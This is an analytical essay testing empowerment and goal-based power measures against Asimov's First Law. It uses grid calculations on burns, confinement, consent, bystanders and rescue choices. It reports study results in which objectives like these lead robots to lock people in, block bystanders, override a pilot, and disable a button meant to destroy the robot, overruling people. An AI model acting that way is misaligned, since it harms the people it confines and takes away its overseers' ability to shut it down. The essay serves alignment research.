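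The best reply is that empowerment was defined for one agent at a time, and the definition doesn't require a robot to compare one person's bits with another's. Designers could measure each loss as a share of what that person normally has. Death would then be a 100% loss for everyone, whether they started with 13 cells or 41. Designers could also assign the same fixed penalty to every death, which would break the tie between death and the grip. Both repairs assume that people's lives count equally. That is surely right, but designers have to add the assumption themselves because it isn't part of the measure. Measuring losses as shares also fails for a person whose normal score is zero, because it would mean dividing by zero.

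The measure is easier to defend against the charge that it treats disability as a defect of the person. Empowerment depends on a person's surroundings as well as their body, so a ramp can raise it, just as a new leg can. Shiffrin makes a similar point about deafness, which is often a harm in a mostly hearing community. On Martha's Vineyard in the nineteenth century, both hearing and deaf people used sign language, so being deaf there might have been a much smaller harm or none.

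The disability weights support her point. When Salomon and colleagues added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people to their description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Those difficulties depend partly on whether other people can sign. In the study of injured patients, the weights were lower than the general public's for spinal cord injury at the neck but higher for most other injuries. People who haven't lived with a condition may overestimate or underestimate its severity, and a robot's designers could make the same mistake when deciding which abilities to model.

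### Being worse off than one would have been

Deciding which ranking is right requires an account of harm. Under the comparative account, the most widely accepted in philosophy, an event harms a person overall if they would have been better off without it. Both the burn and the locked room are harmful under this account, but it doesn't determine which is worse because it doesn't specify what makes a person well off.

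Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula that a machine could use. Suppose an agent takes action a and the outcome is y. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm compared with a default action ā is

h(a, y) = Σ over y* of P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}.

Here U is how well off the person is, and y* is an outcome the default action might have produced. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have produced y* for this person, given what actually happened. The maximum sets the harm to zero when the person would have been no better off under the default, so benefits to some people can't cancel harm to others.

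The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but half of the people the second one kills would have survived without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

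A robot that averaged empowerment would be indifferent between these treatments. If survivors can reach 41 cells, the average is 4.29 bits in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent maximising an average in this way is indifferent to harm, in the sense that it will accept more harm for an equal increase in benefit. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh,

where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. U could be the person's empowerment. The second treatment would then carry an expected harm of 0.54 bits, and any λ above zero would make the robot choose the first.

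The penalty would make empowerment more sensitive to who or what causes a loss, but not to pain or scars. If U measures empowerment and is the same with and without a burn, h is zero and so is the penalty. The formula reproduces whichever ranking its designers put into U, so using disability weights instead would give no penalty for the locked room.

Calculating harm also requires knowledge that calculating empowerment doesn't. The robot must estimate whether a patient who died under one treatment would have lived under the other, which it can't determine from outcome statistics alone. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when the causal model is unknown.

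Someone must also choose the default action against which harm is measured. It might be a placebo in a drug trial and the standard treatment in a negligence case. A robot that walks past a person locked in a room does harm if the default is what a considerate helper would do, but not if the default is to leave things as they are.

Philosophers disagree about such omissions. In a case that Ben Bradley devised, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. The comparative account seems to imply that Batman has harmed Robin, which Bradley finds implausible. Hanna (2015) defends the account in *Harm*, arguing that the Joker would have harmed Robin slightly if he had persuaded Batman to keep the clubs, and that Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin. By this reasoning, a robot that was about to unlock the door and then dropped the plan would harm the person inside, while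 a robot that never considered unlocking it might not. It would be strange to build that distinction into a rule about allowing harm through inaction.

The comparison also causes trouble when a harm would happen anyway. Shiffrin holds that it is harmful and wrong to kill an innocent person even if somebody else would have killed them immediately. Under a simple comparison, the victim is no worse off. Empowerment has the same flaw over its short horizon. A person who is certain to die within 4 steps already has a score of zero, so killing them now doesn't reduce it.

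### Harm as a conflict with the will

Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts of harm. As Rabenberg quotes her, a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it causes "a substantial clash or a severe gulf" between it and their will. Injury and confinement are both harms in this sense when they impose a life or experience that people can't make their own.

Shiffrin's account of harm is closer to empowerment than any ranking of wounds is. She describes death as an extreme version of other harms because it eliminates a person's ability to exert and carry out their will, while other harms only obstruct it. Death likewise removes all of a person's empowerment, while injury and restraint reduce it. This resemblance could give the measure a philosophical basis that its origin in communication theory does not provide.

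Shiffrin also identifies two limits to the resemblance. She warns that Joseph Raz's view of harms as impediments to autonomy could be read too broadly. If every obstacle to shaping one's own life were a harm, it would be hard to explain why preventing harm should take priority over providing benefits. Empowerment is this broad, since blocking a distant cell and locking a person in differ only in how many bits they reduce empowerment by. She also warns that a view based only on abilities tends to leave out temporary but intrusive conditions such as pain. For Shiffrin, pain is a harm because it forces something alien into a person's awareness, whether or not it stops them from doing anything.

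A deeper difference is that empowerment doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If two people are locked in identical rooms, both lose 2.19 bits of empowerment, even if one is desperate to leave and the other is happily reading and has no wish to go out. On Shiffrin's account, confining the first person is clearly a harm, but confining the second is much less clearly one.

Ignoring people's wishes can also help empowerment avoid two of Rabenberg's objections to Shiffrin's account of harm. Rabenberg is sure that mice can be harmed but doubts that they have wills. He also describes a man so severely depressed that he wants nothing, who is still harmed if someone breaks his arm. Empowerment counts both as harmed, provided that the injury limits what the mouse or the man can do, because it depends on what they could do and not on what they want. It does no better than Shiffrin's account when someone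 breaks and restores a person's arm while that person is unconscious. It also doesn't help with the case of a child whose parent makes her stop playing in the mud. Rabenberg denies that this harms the child, but a robot that carried her indoors would lower her empowerment score.

Neither account of harm supports either ranking as it stands. Under both accounts, locking up or holding a person who wants to leave is a harm, so injury scales can't be a complete guide to how robots should treat people. The burn is also a serious harm under both, and death is not equivalent to a grip that is about to end. Empowerment gets the comparisons involving the burn and death wrong, though they are among the easiest that a replacement for the First Law would face.

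## Prohibiting harm compared with trading it off

Better numbers for burns and deaths would correct many of empowerment's rankings, but they would not turn it into a rule. A harm rule divides a robot's possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and the robot chooses among the permitted ones on other grounds, such as finishing its task. With a quantity, every action gets a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest. Any harm that lowers the score by a finite amount is then acceptable if a large enough gain outweighs it, whether that gain goes to the same person, another person or the robot.

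### Pushing someone out of the way

In his Scientific American essay, Salge presents this flexibility as an advantage over a fixed rule against pushing people. A robot that preserved empowerment would generally avoid pushing anyone, but it would push a person out of the path of a falling object that would hurt them more than the push might.

On the open grid, we can calculate when the robot would push the person. Suppose the push makes them fall and they lose one of their next 4 steps getting up. They can then reach 25 cells instead of 41, a loss of 0.71 bits, so the robot pushes them only if the object has more than a 13% chance of killing them. If getting up takes two steps, the threshold rises to 31%. Most people would want to be pushed if they had a 5% chance of being crushed, but the robot would not push them.

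The case is a good argument against the rule "don't push humans", but that rule is cruder than Asimov's First Law, which gives the robot reasons both to push and not to push because it also covers harm through inaction. Designers could settle this conflict without measuring anyone's options by allowing a small injury that prevents a larger one to the same person. This is also the easiest kind of trade to accept, because the person who is bruised is also the one whose life is saved.

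### Combining the three quantities

Salge and Polani discuss a case in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful. A strict reading of the Three Laws forbids the scratch, because the First Law takes priority over any benefit the robots provide. Salge and Polani think that some harms, such as this scratch, must be slight enough that causing them is better than losing every robot.

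Salge and Polani considered keeping Asimov's order of priorities, with human empowerment first and the other two quantities used only to break ties. They rejected this because there would be hardly any ties. Some action will nearly always raise the person's empowerment by a tiny amount, and a strict order would make the robot take that action even if it destroyed the robot. Asimov's laws avoid this problem because most actions injure nobody, so the First Law permits them and the Second and Third Laws can decide among them.

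Small losses can add up if designers treat small differences in a person's empowerment as ties. If the threshold were 0.05 bits, a robot could block one of the person's 41 reachable cells for its own convenience, then another, until 29 were left. Each loss would be below the threshold, but they would total half a bit.

A weighted sum avoids both difficulties, but somebody has to choose the weights. The companion in the dungeon game gave the player's empowerment a weight of 0.5 and its own a weight of 0.2. If a robot used those weights on the open grid, where it can also reach 41 cells, its own destruction would lower the sum by 0.2 × 5.36 = 1.07 points. A leg injury that halved the person's speed would lower it by 0.5 × 1.66 = 0.83 points. Even without counting transfer empowerment, the robot would let the person be injured to save itself. If its own empowerment had a weight of 0.15, its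 destruction would lower the sum by only 0.80 points, and it would protect the person's leg instead. Information theory gives no reason to prefer one of these weights over the other.

Salge and Polani argue that the companion may well have served the player by saving itself first and letting the player take a hit, since the player lost a life point but kept a companion. This assumes that the companion's forward model correctly predicted that the hit would be minor. They still want a non-arbitrary trade-off, and suggest that their conjecture about long horizons might supply one. Without robots, people would have nothing to carry out their commands and less protection from danger, and rebuilding the robots would take a lot of work. Over a long enough horizon, all these losses would reduce human empowerment. A robot's survival would then be worth whatever human options it later preserved, and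 nobody would have to assign it a weight.

It would be easier to do without a separate weight for transfer empowerment. Salge and Polani point out that if a person could sense everything the robot can, human empowerment would already include the person's influence on what the robot senses. They keep the two separate so that designers can prioritize human empowerment. They expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, but do not estimate how much more.

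The conjecture about long horizons is plausible for a robot that serves one person, though it replaces the choice of weights with the choice of a horizon. Very long horizons can give every place the same score or extend past the end of the person's life. The scratch case also gives the conjecture little support. A scratch doesn't reduce the person's empowerment, so a robot guided by human empowerment would inflict one to save a single robot, or even to spare a person a short detour. A First Law robot that looked equally far ahead would also hesitate to sacrifice the other robots, because people would later come to harm without them. Salge and Polani describe the benefit of the scratch as preventing "many more and worse injuries", but a robot that counted bits of empowerment would often get such a comparison of injuries wrong.

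### Confining people to protect them

The robots in the film *I, Robot* also accept harm to some people in order to prevent worse injuries, and they justify confining people this way. In Asimov's 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, robots adopt a related "Zeroth Law" that places humanity as a whole above any individual. Salge claims that empowerment would avoid the film's outcome because confinement reduces empowerment. But a risk of death also reduces it, and a robot guided by empowerment would compare the two.

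Let p be the risk that a person dies within the horizon if they stay free, and suppose that locking them in a room removes it. C(free) is their empowerment on the open grid without the danger, and C(room) is their empowerment in the room. Since a risk they cannot influence reduces empowerment in proportion, the robot locks the door when

(1 − p) × C(free) < C(room),

which is the same as

p > 1 − C(room)/C(free).

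The threshold depends on the horizon and on the size of the room. These figures are for a person in the centre:

| Horizon (steps) | Room of 3 by 3 cells | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 | 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any risk | any risk | any risk | any risk |
| 4 | 41% | 13% | 3% | any risk |
| 6 | 51% | 28% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 59% | 40% | 28% | 19% |

If the room is small and empowerment is measured over several steps, Salge is right about everyday dangers. A robot that minimised bodily harm, and did not count confinement as harm, would lock people up to avoid the slightest risk, whereas one that preserved their empowerment would leave them free unless the danger was severe. Many people would want the second robot to act sooner, for instance by holding a door shut against a fire.

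The robot can justify locking a person in more easily when the room is larger, and the protection disappears once the room contains every cell the person could reach within the horizon. Like locking the large house, locking a room of 9 by 9 cells doesn't reduce the empowerment of a person in the centre over 4 steps, so any risk at all is enough to justify it.

A longer horizon raises the threshold in the table, but it also exposes the person to a continuing danger for more steps. If the danger is the same at every step and the horizon is 4 steps, the robot locks the person in the small room when the risk of death is above about 12% per step. With 100 steps, 1.5% per step is enough, and with 1,000 steps, 0.19%. This is because the person's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the horizon, while C(free) grows only logarithmically. However slight a constant danger is, the robot will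 keep the person locked in throughout if the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon might settle the weights, but it also brings the robot closer to the film's policy when a danger never goes away.

Confinement becomes easier to justify when it protects other people. A robot that added up everyone's empowerment over 4 steps would lock one person in the small room to spare 41 others a 1% risk of death each. Quarantine is justified by similar reasoning, so this may sometimes be the right decision. But the confined person's loss of empowerment only counts against confinement and doesn't rule it out.

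An assistant can also block someone who is in no danger. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. Without noise, this is equivalent to preserving empowerment. With a long enough horizon, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and moved aside to let it collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, the assistant stood in the way, because entering the tunnel would have left the other agent with fewer places to go.

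### Options that people want to give up

Cannell's essay, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a much broader claim for empowerment than Salge and Polani do. He argues that an advanced AI would not need a detailed model of human values to be safe. Health, wealth and knowledge help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI that gave people more of these would help them whatever their goals were.

Several readers objected that such a system would never let people use up what it gave them. According to another commenter, Charlie Steiner's objection was that the AI would want him to accumulate resources but not spend them. Stephen Zhao argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if that leaves them with fewer options. His examples were tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. He thought the clearest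 example came from the commenter JenniferRM, who had asked how the AI would respond to someone who had decided to die.

Zhao also cited evidence from a game. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues trained a software copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft. When the copilot's reward gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it tended to override the pilot and hover. A craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground, so rewarding the copilot for preserving the pilot's options can lead it to prevent the landing the pilot wants.

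Cannell replied that the game's time horizon was too short. If a lander had limited fuel and its crew had years of work to do after touchdown, preserving their options would mean landing safely. He conceded to Steiner that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He suggested that designers could make the AI discount the future as people do, or use learned human values for short-term wants and empowerment for the long term. He also held that a well-designed AI would prevent suicide, and he saw it as an advantage of empowerment that an AI pursuing it would do so. People who support the laws that permit assisted dying in several countries would see this as a flaw.

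In another exchange, a commenter listed restrictions that most people welcome, such as fences beside stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that keep live wires out of reach. Cannell answered that these can increase empowerment, because disability and death take away far more options than a fence does. The clifftop railing example only partly supports him, because a robot with a horizon of 4 steps would remove the railing from some very dangerous drops. His answer depends on a much longer horizon, over which small chances of a fall add up.

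He added that the AI should use its own understanding of the stairs to calculate a child's empowerment, because the child may not know what a fall would do. This is sensible for a toddler, but with adults it would let a robot overrule anyone who judged a risk differently. It also doesn't answer Zhao's objection, because the protester tied to the tree understands which options they are giving up.

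Asimov's inaction clause can be just as overbearing when a person chooses to do something dangerous. In his 1947 story "Little Lost Robot", people work for short periods near radiation that would harm them only if they stayed too long. Robots keep rushing in to pull them out, so the management has some robots built without the clause. A rule against harm can include an exception for consent, as the rules of surgery and boxing do. Designers could also tell a robot to ignore a loss of empowerment that the person has agreed to, but they would have to add that instruction because the definition of empowerment doesn't take consent into account.

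### Helping one person at another's expense

Bystanders have usually not agreed to lose options so that someone else can gain them. In the November 2025 version of *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used four grids. In some of them, the user and the bystander each had to touch a key and then reach a star. They were not competing, because both could stand on the star at once. The researchers trained assistants on four measures of the user's options, including an estimate of empowerment and a count of reachable states. In one grid, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box and reduced the bystander's empowerment, whichever of the four measures it was trained on.

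Four layouts are too few to show how common the problem is. The table gives the share of the later version's 400 random layouts in which the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
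| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about 5 percentage points or less. The two objectives did not differ significantly in the first two rows, but they did in the last two, where the assistant had more power. When the assistant was most capable in these simulations, maximising empowerment was safer for bystanders than the other objective, but it was still far from safe.

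Yang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the bystander must lose overall. Suppose the assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, each of which costs the bystander at least δ. Let η be a measure of how much more often it does so than the comparison assistant, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The bystander is worse off whenever

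ηδ > ε.

This is close to bookkeeping, but it attributes the cause to the assistant's choices as well as the layout. Yang and colleagues report that their assistants chose such actions even when reversible or mutually beneficial ones were available.

A rule against injuring people would have allowed all of this, since nobody in the simulation could be hurt. A rule that protected every person from restraint would have forbidden freezing the bystander, however much the user gained from it. If the rule also covered obstruction, it would have forbidden closing off the hallway and stopping on the bystander's goal. A clause against inaction would also have forbidden leaving the bystander trapped in a corner.

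Such a rule would need a threshold below which reductions in a person's options are allowed, because otherwise a robot could not walk down a shared corridor. But it would not need to weigh the user's empowerment against the bystander's, as the assistant that maximised the sum of the two did.

A robot that maximizes the sum of two people's empowerment can still reduce one person's to increase the other's. Suppose the user is in the locked room of 3 by 3 cells, and the robot can free them only by locking the bystander in an identical one. With empowerment measured over 4 steps, the user gains 2.19 bits and the bystander loses the same amount, so the robot is indifferent. If the bystander has a phone, being locked in reduces their empowerment by only 1.87 bits, so the robot makes the swap.

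### Constraints, and doing versus allowing harm

Most people would see a difference between leaving one person locked up and locking up another to free them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defended a general principle of this kind, describing people's rights as side constraints that limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of protecting rights. Under a side constraint against injuring people, an agent may not injure one person even to prevent five similar injuries by others. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. Someone who endures an operation to gain years of health benefits from their own suffering, but when one person is injured to keep another safe, the benefit goes to someone other than the person who was injured.

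In her essay "Killing and Letting Die", Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it. She described two cases in which rescuers are driving to save five people from drowning. In the first, they have to leave behind someone else who needs rescuing. In the second, a person is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over them. Foot thought it permissible to leave the one person behind but not to drive over the other. If everyone who survives can reach 41 cells, a robot that adds up empowerment would treat the two cases alike, because in both, saving the five preserves 26.8 bits and the one death loses 5.36.

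The First Law covers both doing harm and allowing it, but it doesn't rank them. In Foot's road example, a robot would break the law whether it drove on or stopped. Designers could fix this by ranking the ban on injuring people above the inaction clause, but they could not simply drop the clause. A character in "Little Lost Robot" explains that a robot without it could drop a heavy weight over a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time, and then choose not to.

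Human empowerment has no separate clauses to rank. The score for an action depends only on the situation it leads to. Dropping a weight on a person and failing to catch a falling one therefore receive the same score if the person would end up equally injured. Subtracting a penalty for harm measured against a default action, as Richens and colleagues propose, would bring back some of the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, provided the default was to do nothing.

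Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, would not regard the absence of a prohibition on harm as a defect. James Rachels argued in 1975 that doing harm is not in itself worse than allowing it. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance with a man who intends to do the same, but finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. The second man seems no better than the first. Samuel Scheffler also questioned such prohibitions in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). If injuring people is so objectionable, it seems odd to forbid one injury that would prevent five others exactly like it.

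This reply is stronger for robots than for people in one respect. People who let strangers come to harm can often plead fear, exhaustion, or the demands of their own lives. A robot has no obvious claim to these excuses, so there is a better case for holding it responsible for the harm it allows.

But a consequentialist also has good reasons to give a robot a firm rule. A robot that trades one person's injury for a larger benefit relies on a forecast of that benefit, and the forecast may be wrong. Choosing the action with the highest estimated score makes this worse, because the highest estimates tend to be too high. The injury is immediate and usually much more certain than the benefit. People would also have reason to avoid a robot that might injure them whenever it calculated that someone else would gain more, and they would then lose its help.

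Many defenders of constraints allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and the scratch case relies on the same intuition. A designer could combine the two approaches by having a robot maximise human empowerment subject to a limit on the probability that its own actions injure anyone. The limit could not be zero, or the robot would hardly be able to move near people. Someone would have to choose the limit, just as someone has to choose the weights in a sum. They would also have to decide what counts as an injury and which emergencies would suspend the limit. But outside those emergencies, the robot could not exceed the limit just because it expected to increase empowerment more by doing so.

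## Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

A robot that trades one person's options against another's should at least count options that matter to someone. Empowerment, measured as channel capacity, counts every outcome a person can distinguish, including outcomes nobody would want. Some researchers have therefore replaced channel capacity with goal-based power, which is calculated from the probability that a person would reach each of many possible goals if they pursued it. The robot doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it needs a list of goals that people might have.

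### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that a robot maximising capacity can leave a person unable to reach any of their goals. In one example, the person has four possible goals and three steps, and the robot decides which controls will work. It can connect either a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals or the controls that lead to the goals.

With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each step. These eight choices over three steps give 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, the person can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none of them, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. The robot connects the switches because they give the person more possible histories.

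These figures count whole histories, while the grid example counts only final states. Counting only final states here would not change the robot's choice. After three steps, there would be 64 possible arrangements of the switches (6 bits), compared with five possible positions for the person, which are the four goals and the starting point (2.32 bits).

A defender of capacity could reply that the switches are useless only because the list of goals leaves them out, and that somebody might want the third switch up. If every arrangement of the switches were a goal, goal-based power would also be higher for the board, again by 6 bits to 2.32. The improvement therefore comes from the list of goals, and a poor list would make the measure poor.

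Goal-based power also reflects a fault that capacity does not. If someone secretly swaps the wires of two buttons, capacity stays the same, as it does whenever a person's choices are reversed. But a person who doesn't know about the swap will keep getting the wrong result, so their goal-based power falls sharply.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 randomly generated states, 50 in each of 1,000 environments, to see how often the measures disagree outside examples designed to make them disagree. In each state, the person could choose among eight actions, which led with random probabilities to five outcomes that served as the goals. The researchers compared capacity with goal revelation, which is how much an observer would learn about which goal the person was pursuing, and with the attainment floor, which is a guaranteed minimum for goal revelation, calculated from goal-based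 power.

Capacity and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the attainment floor did in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. However, every outcome in the simulation was a goal, so there were no useless switches. The measures could agree much less often in environments that have such switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures would be a safe objective by itself.

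### From one goal to a whole population

The measure that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 starts with one person and one goal. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's capability for goal g in state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g,

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state that doesn't satisfy g,

C(s, g) = γ × (the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′) otherwise.

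This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted by a factor γ just below 1 for every step it takes. Like a horizon, the discount limits how much later steps count, but without a sharp cut-off. If a robot grips someone for 4 steps and then lets go, they can still reach their goals, only later. With γ = 0.99 and the settings below, the delay lowers their power by about 0.12 bits, so a brief grip no longer gets the same score as death.

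The next step combines the goals into the person's individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Another requires a preference for reliability, which makes ζ greater than 1. They argue for ζ = 2. A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. With the 41 cells as goals and no discounting, a person on the open grid again has 5.36 bits. Someone whose tremor makes them hit the wrong one of two buttons 10% of the time has log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.70 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone with a steady hand.

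The capabilities come from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, so more options are not always better. Suppose a person picks the option they want nine times out of ten when there are two, and makes more mistakes as options are added. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the robot would offer about eight options, whereas a robot maximising capacity would offer as many as it could.

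The third formula combines everyone's individual power:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ × I_h(s)).

The parameter ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, each person who can reach k goals for certain adds 1/k to a total that the robot tries to keep small. A free person on the open grid adds 1/41, a person in the locked room of nine cells adds 1/9, and a person with no choice adds 1. Doubling someone's goals from 2 to 4 lowers the total by 0.25, but doubling them from 41 to 82 lowers it by only 0.012. The total includes bystanders, whereas Yang and colleagues' assistants served a single user and disempowered bystanders.

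A last formula covers the future and its uncertainty:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ over u ≥ t of γ_r^(u−t) × 2^(−η × P(s_u)))^ρ].

γ_r discounts later moments, η penalises power that is uneven over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The robot usually chooses actions that lead to a high L, but not always the highest, in case L leaves out something important about power.

Evidence from simulations is limited. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot on an earlier version of the measure in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a person from the cell they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which cell that was, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Nothing in that world could hurt anyone. Every open cell was also a possible goal, so a robot maximising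 capacity would have had a reason to open the door too.

Salge and Polani conjectured that a robot would look after itself if it cared about people's options over a long enough horizon. The 2026 paper supports this conjecture for a different measure of power. In a mathematical example, Heitzig and Potham found that their robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. The robot would thus usually overrule a person who wanted to destroy it. It would leave a pause button working unless it expected people to press the button too often or its help was too valuable.

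### Giving people the means to do harm

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that their robot would hand over a dangerous object only if self-harm was very unlikely. They expect the robot to be even more reluctant when the object might be used to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality. They do not formally analyze either case.

The grid allows a rough check, which is not part of their paper. Set ξ, η and ρ to 1, leave out discounting, and suppose a tool raises the number of goals a person can reach from 41 to 66, as the phone did for outcomes. If there is a probability p that the person will immediately kill themselves with it, the robot provides the tool when

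(1 − p)/66 + p < 1/41,

which means when p is below 0.94%. If the danger is instead that the person will kill a bystander who can reach 41 goals, the threshold is 0.95%. The robot is very slightly more willing to risk the bystander's life, because the killer survives and keeps the tool. In this case the aversion to inequality doesn't produce the extra reluctance that Heitzig and Potham expect. A weapon that could kill several people, or that narrowed other people's options just by being there, would give the robot more reason to withhold it.

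A threshold of almost 1% is still much too high for a kitchen knife, but the new measure makes the robot more careful with people's lives than averaging empowerment does. The next table gives the immediate risk of death that each method treats as equally bad as a certain, permanent loss.

| Certain loss | Equivalent risk of death, averaging empowerment | Equivalent risk of death, goal-based power |
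|---|---|---|
| One reachable cell out of 41 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Robot parked in the next cell | 2% | 0.2% |
| Leg injury that halves the person's speed | 31% | 5% |
| Locked room of 3 by 3 cells | 41% | 9% |

Raising ρ to 2 would lower the figure for the leg injury to 0.5%. Designers can therefore make the robot as cautious about death as they like, but they have to choose ρ, just as they would have to choose a penalty in bits.

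### A painful burn

Goal-based power could count pain as a loss, since almost everyone has the goal of avoiding it, but this depends on which goals are on the list. The results in this test are derived from the definitions, not from experiments, and they again leave out discounting.

If each state of the world records which of the 41 cells the person is in and whether they are in pain, there are 82 states, and the simplest list of goals includes every state. A comfortable person can reach the 41 painless states. A person with a burn that hurts constantly but doesn't slow them down can reach the 41 painful ones. Under the neutrality axiom, "be here in pain" counts as much as "be here without pain", so both people have 5.36 bits of power, and the burn doesn't lower the measure.

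If pain comes and goes at random, with an even chance of being present at the end, the person can reach each of the 82 states with probability one half. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(82 × ¼) = 4.36 bits. The robot would prefer the person to be in constant pain rather than in pain half the time, because constant pain is more predictable.

Now suppose the goals are the 41 positions plus 41 goals of the form "be here without pain". A comfortable person satisfies two goals at each cell they walk to, so they can reach all 82 and have 6.36 bits. The burned person is in constant pain, so they can reach only the 41 position goals and have 5.36 bits, exactly 1 bit less.

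This list also removes the perverse reward for a sprained ankle that hurts only when the person moves. With the sprain, the person can reach any of 41 cells, 25 of them without pain, which makes 66 goals, or 6.04 bits. The sprain lowers this measure by 0.31 bits, whereas it raised empowerment by 0.69 bits, so the robot no longer has a reason to withhold a painkiller.

How much constant pain reduces a person's measured power depends on how many painless goals the designer lists. With three for each cell, such as being free of burning, of aching and of itching, the loss would be 2 bits. With four it would be 2.32 bits, more than the 2.19 bits for the locked room. The axioms don't determine how many to list. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can distort the measure if some goals come in many more variations than others, and they suggest avoiding this by making every state a goal, but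 with that list the burn doesn't reduce measured power at all.

Someone must therefore decide that freedom from pain matters, and how much, which brings back part of the meaning of "harm". Letting the robot choose the list of goals is also risky, because a robot maximising this kind of power can game the choice, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note.

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, first published in 1990, showed that counting people's options is the only way to compare their freedom that satisfies three plausible axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced this result mainly to the axiom that all sets containing a single option offer equal freedom, however good or bad the option is. When he weakened the other two axioms, the ranking still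 depended only on the number of options, though extra options could stop making a difference beyond some limit. Neutrality has much the same effect on goal-based measures of power.

Heitzig and Potham say that the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities inspired their measure. But Foster reports that Sen defined capabilities as real freedoms to achieve what people "value and have reason to value". Their measure drops that condition because it is neutral between goals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum derived a list of central capabilities from the requirements of human dignity. Unlike the neutral measure, her list openly depends on a view of what matters in a human life.

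A robot could instead weight goals by how likely people are to have them, an extension that Heitzig and Potham consider. Suppose it learned that people want to be somewhere without pain nine times as often as they want to be there in pain. If it weighted the 82 states accordingly, the burn would reduce the person's power by log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and no designer would have had to set that amount directly.

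However, people can stop wanting what they can't have. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government closes the medical schools, and who then comes to prefer farming. If his preferences determine which options count, Bob regains his freedom by giving up on medicine. For the same reason, someone who has lived for years in pain or in a locked room could appear to lose very little. Other theorists would count only reasonable preferences, but people disagree about what is reasonable. Costella argues that a measure can still use a person's own preferences if it accounts for how choosing between options lets people express what they care about. To apply this solution, a robot would need to know much more about a person than it would to count the cells they can reach.

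### Choosing whom to rescue

A calculation from the formula for P shows that an aversion to inequality doesn't stop a robot from favoring the rescue of people with more options. Suppose a robot can save only one of two people, one who can reach 41 cells and one whose leg injury limits them to 13. Whoever dies has 0 bits and adds 1 to the total. The total is 1 + 1/41 = 1.024 if the robot saves the first person and 1 + 1/13 = 1.077 if it saves the second. The robot chooses the smaller total, so it saves the person with more options.

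Changing ξ can't reverse this choice, because whichever person survives, the other ends up at the bottom of the scale, and the outcomes differ only in how well off the survivor is. The objection that a robot counting options would value disabled people's lives less therefore still applies.

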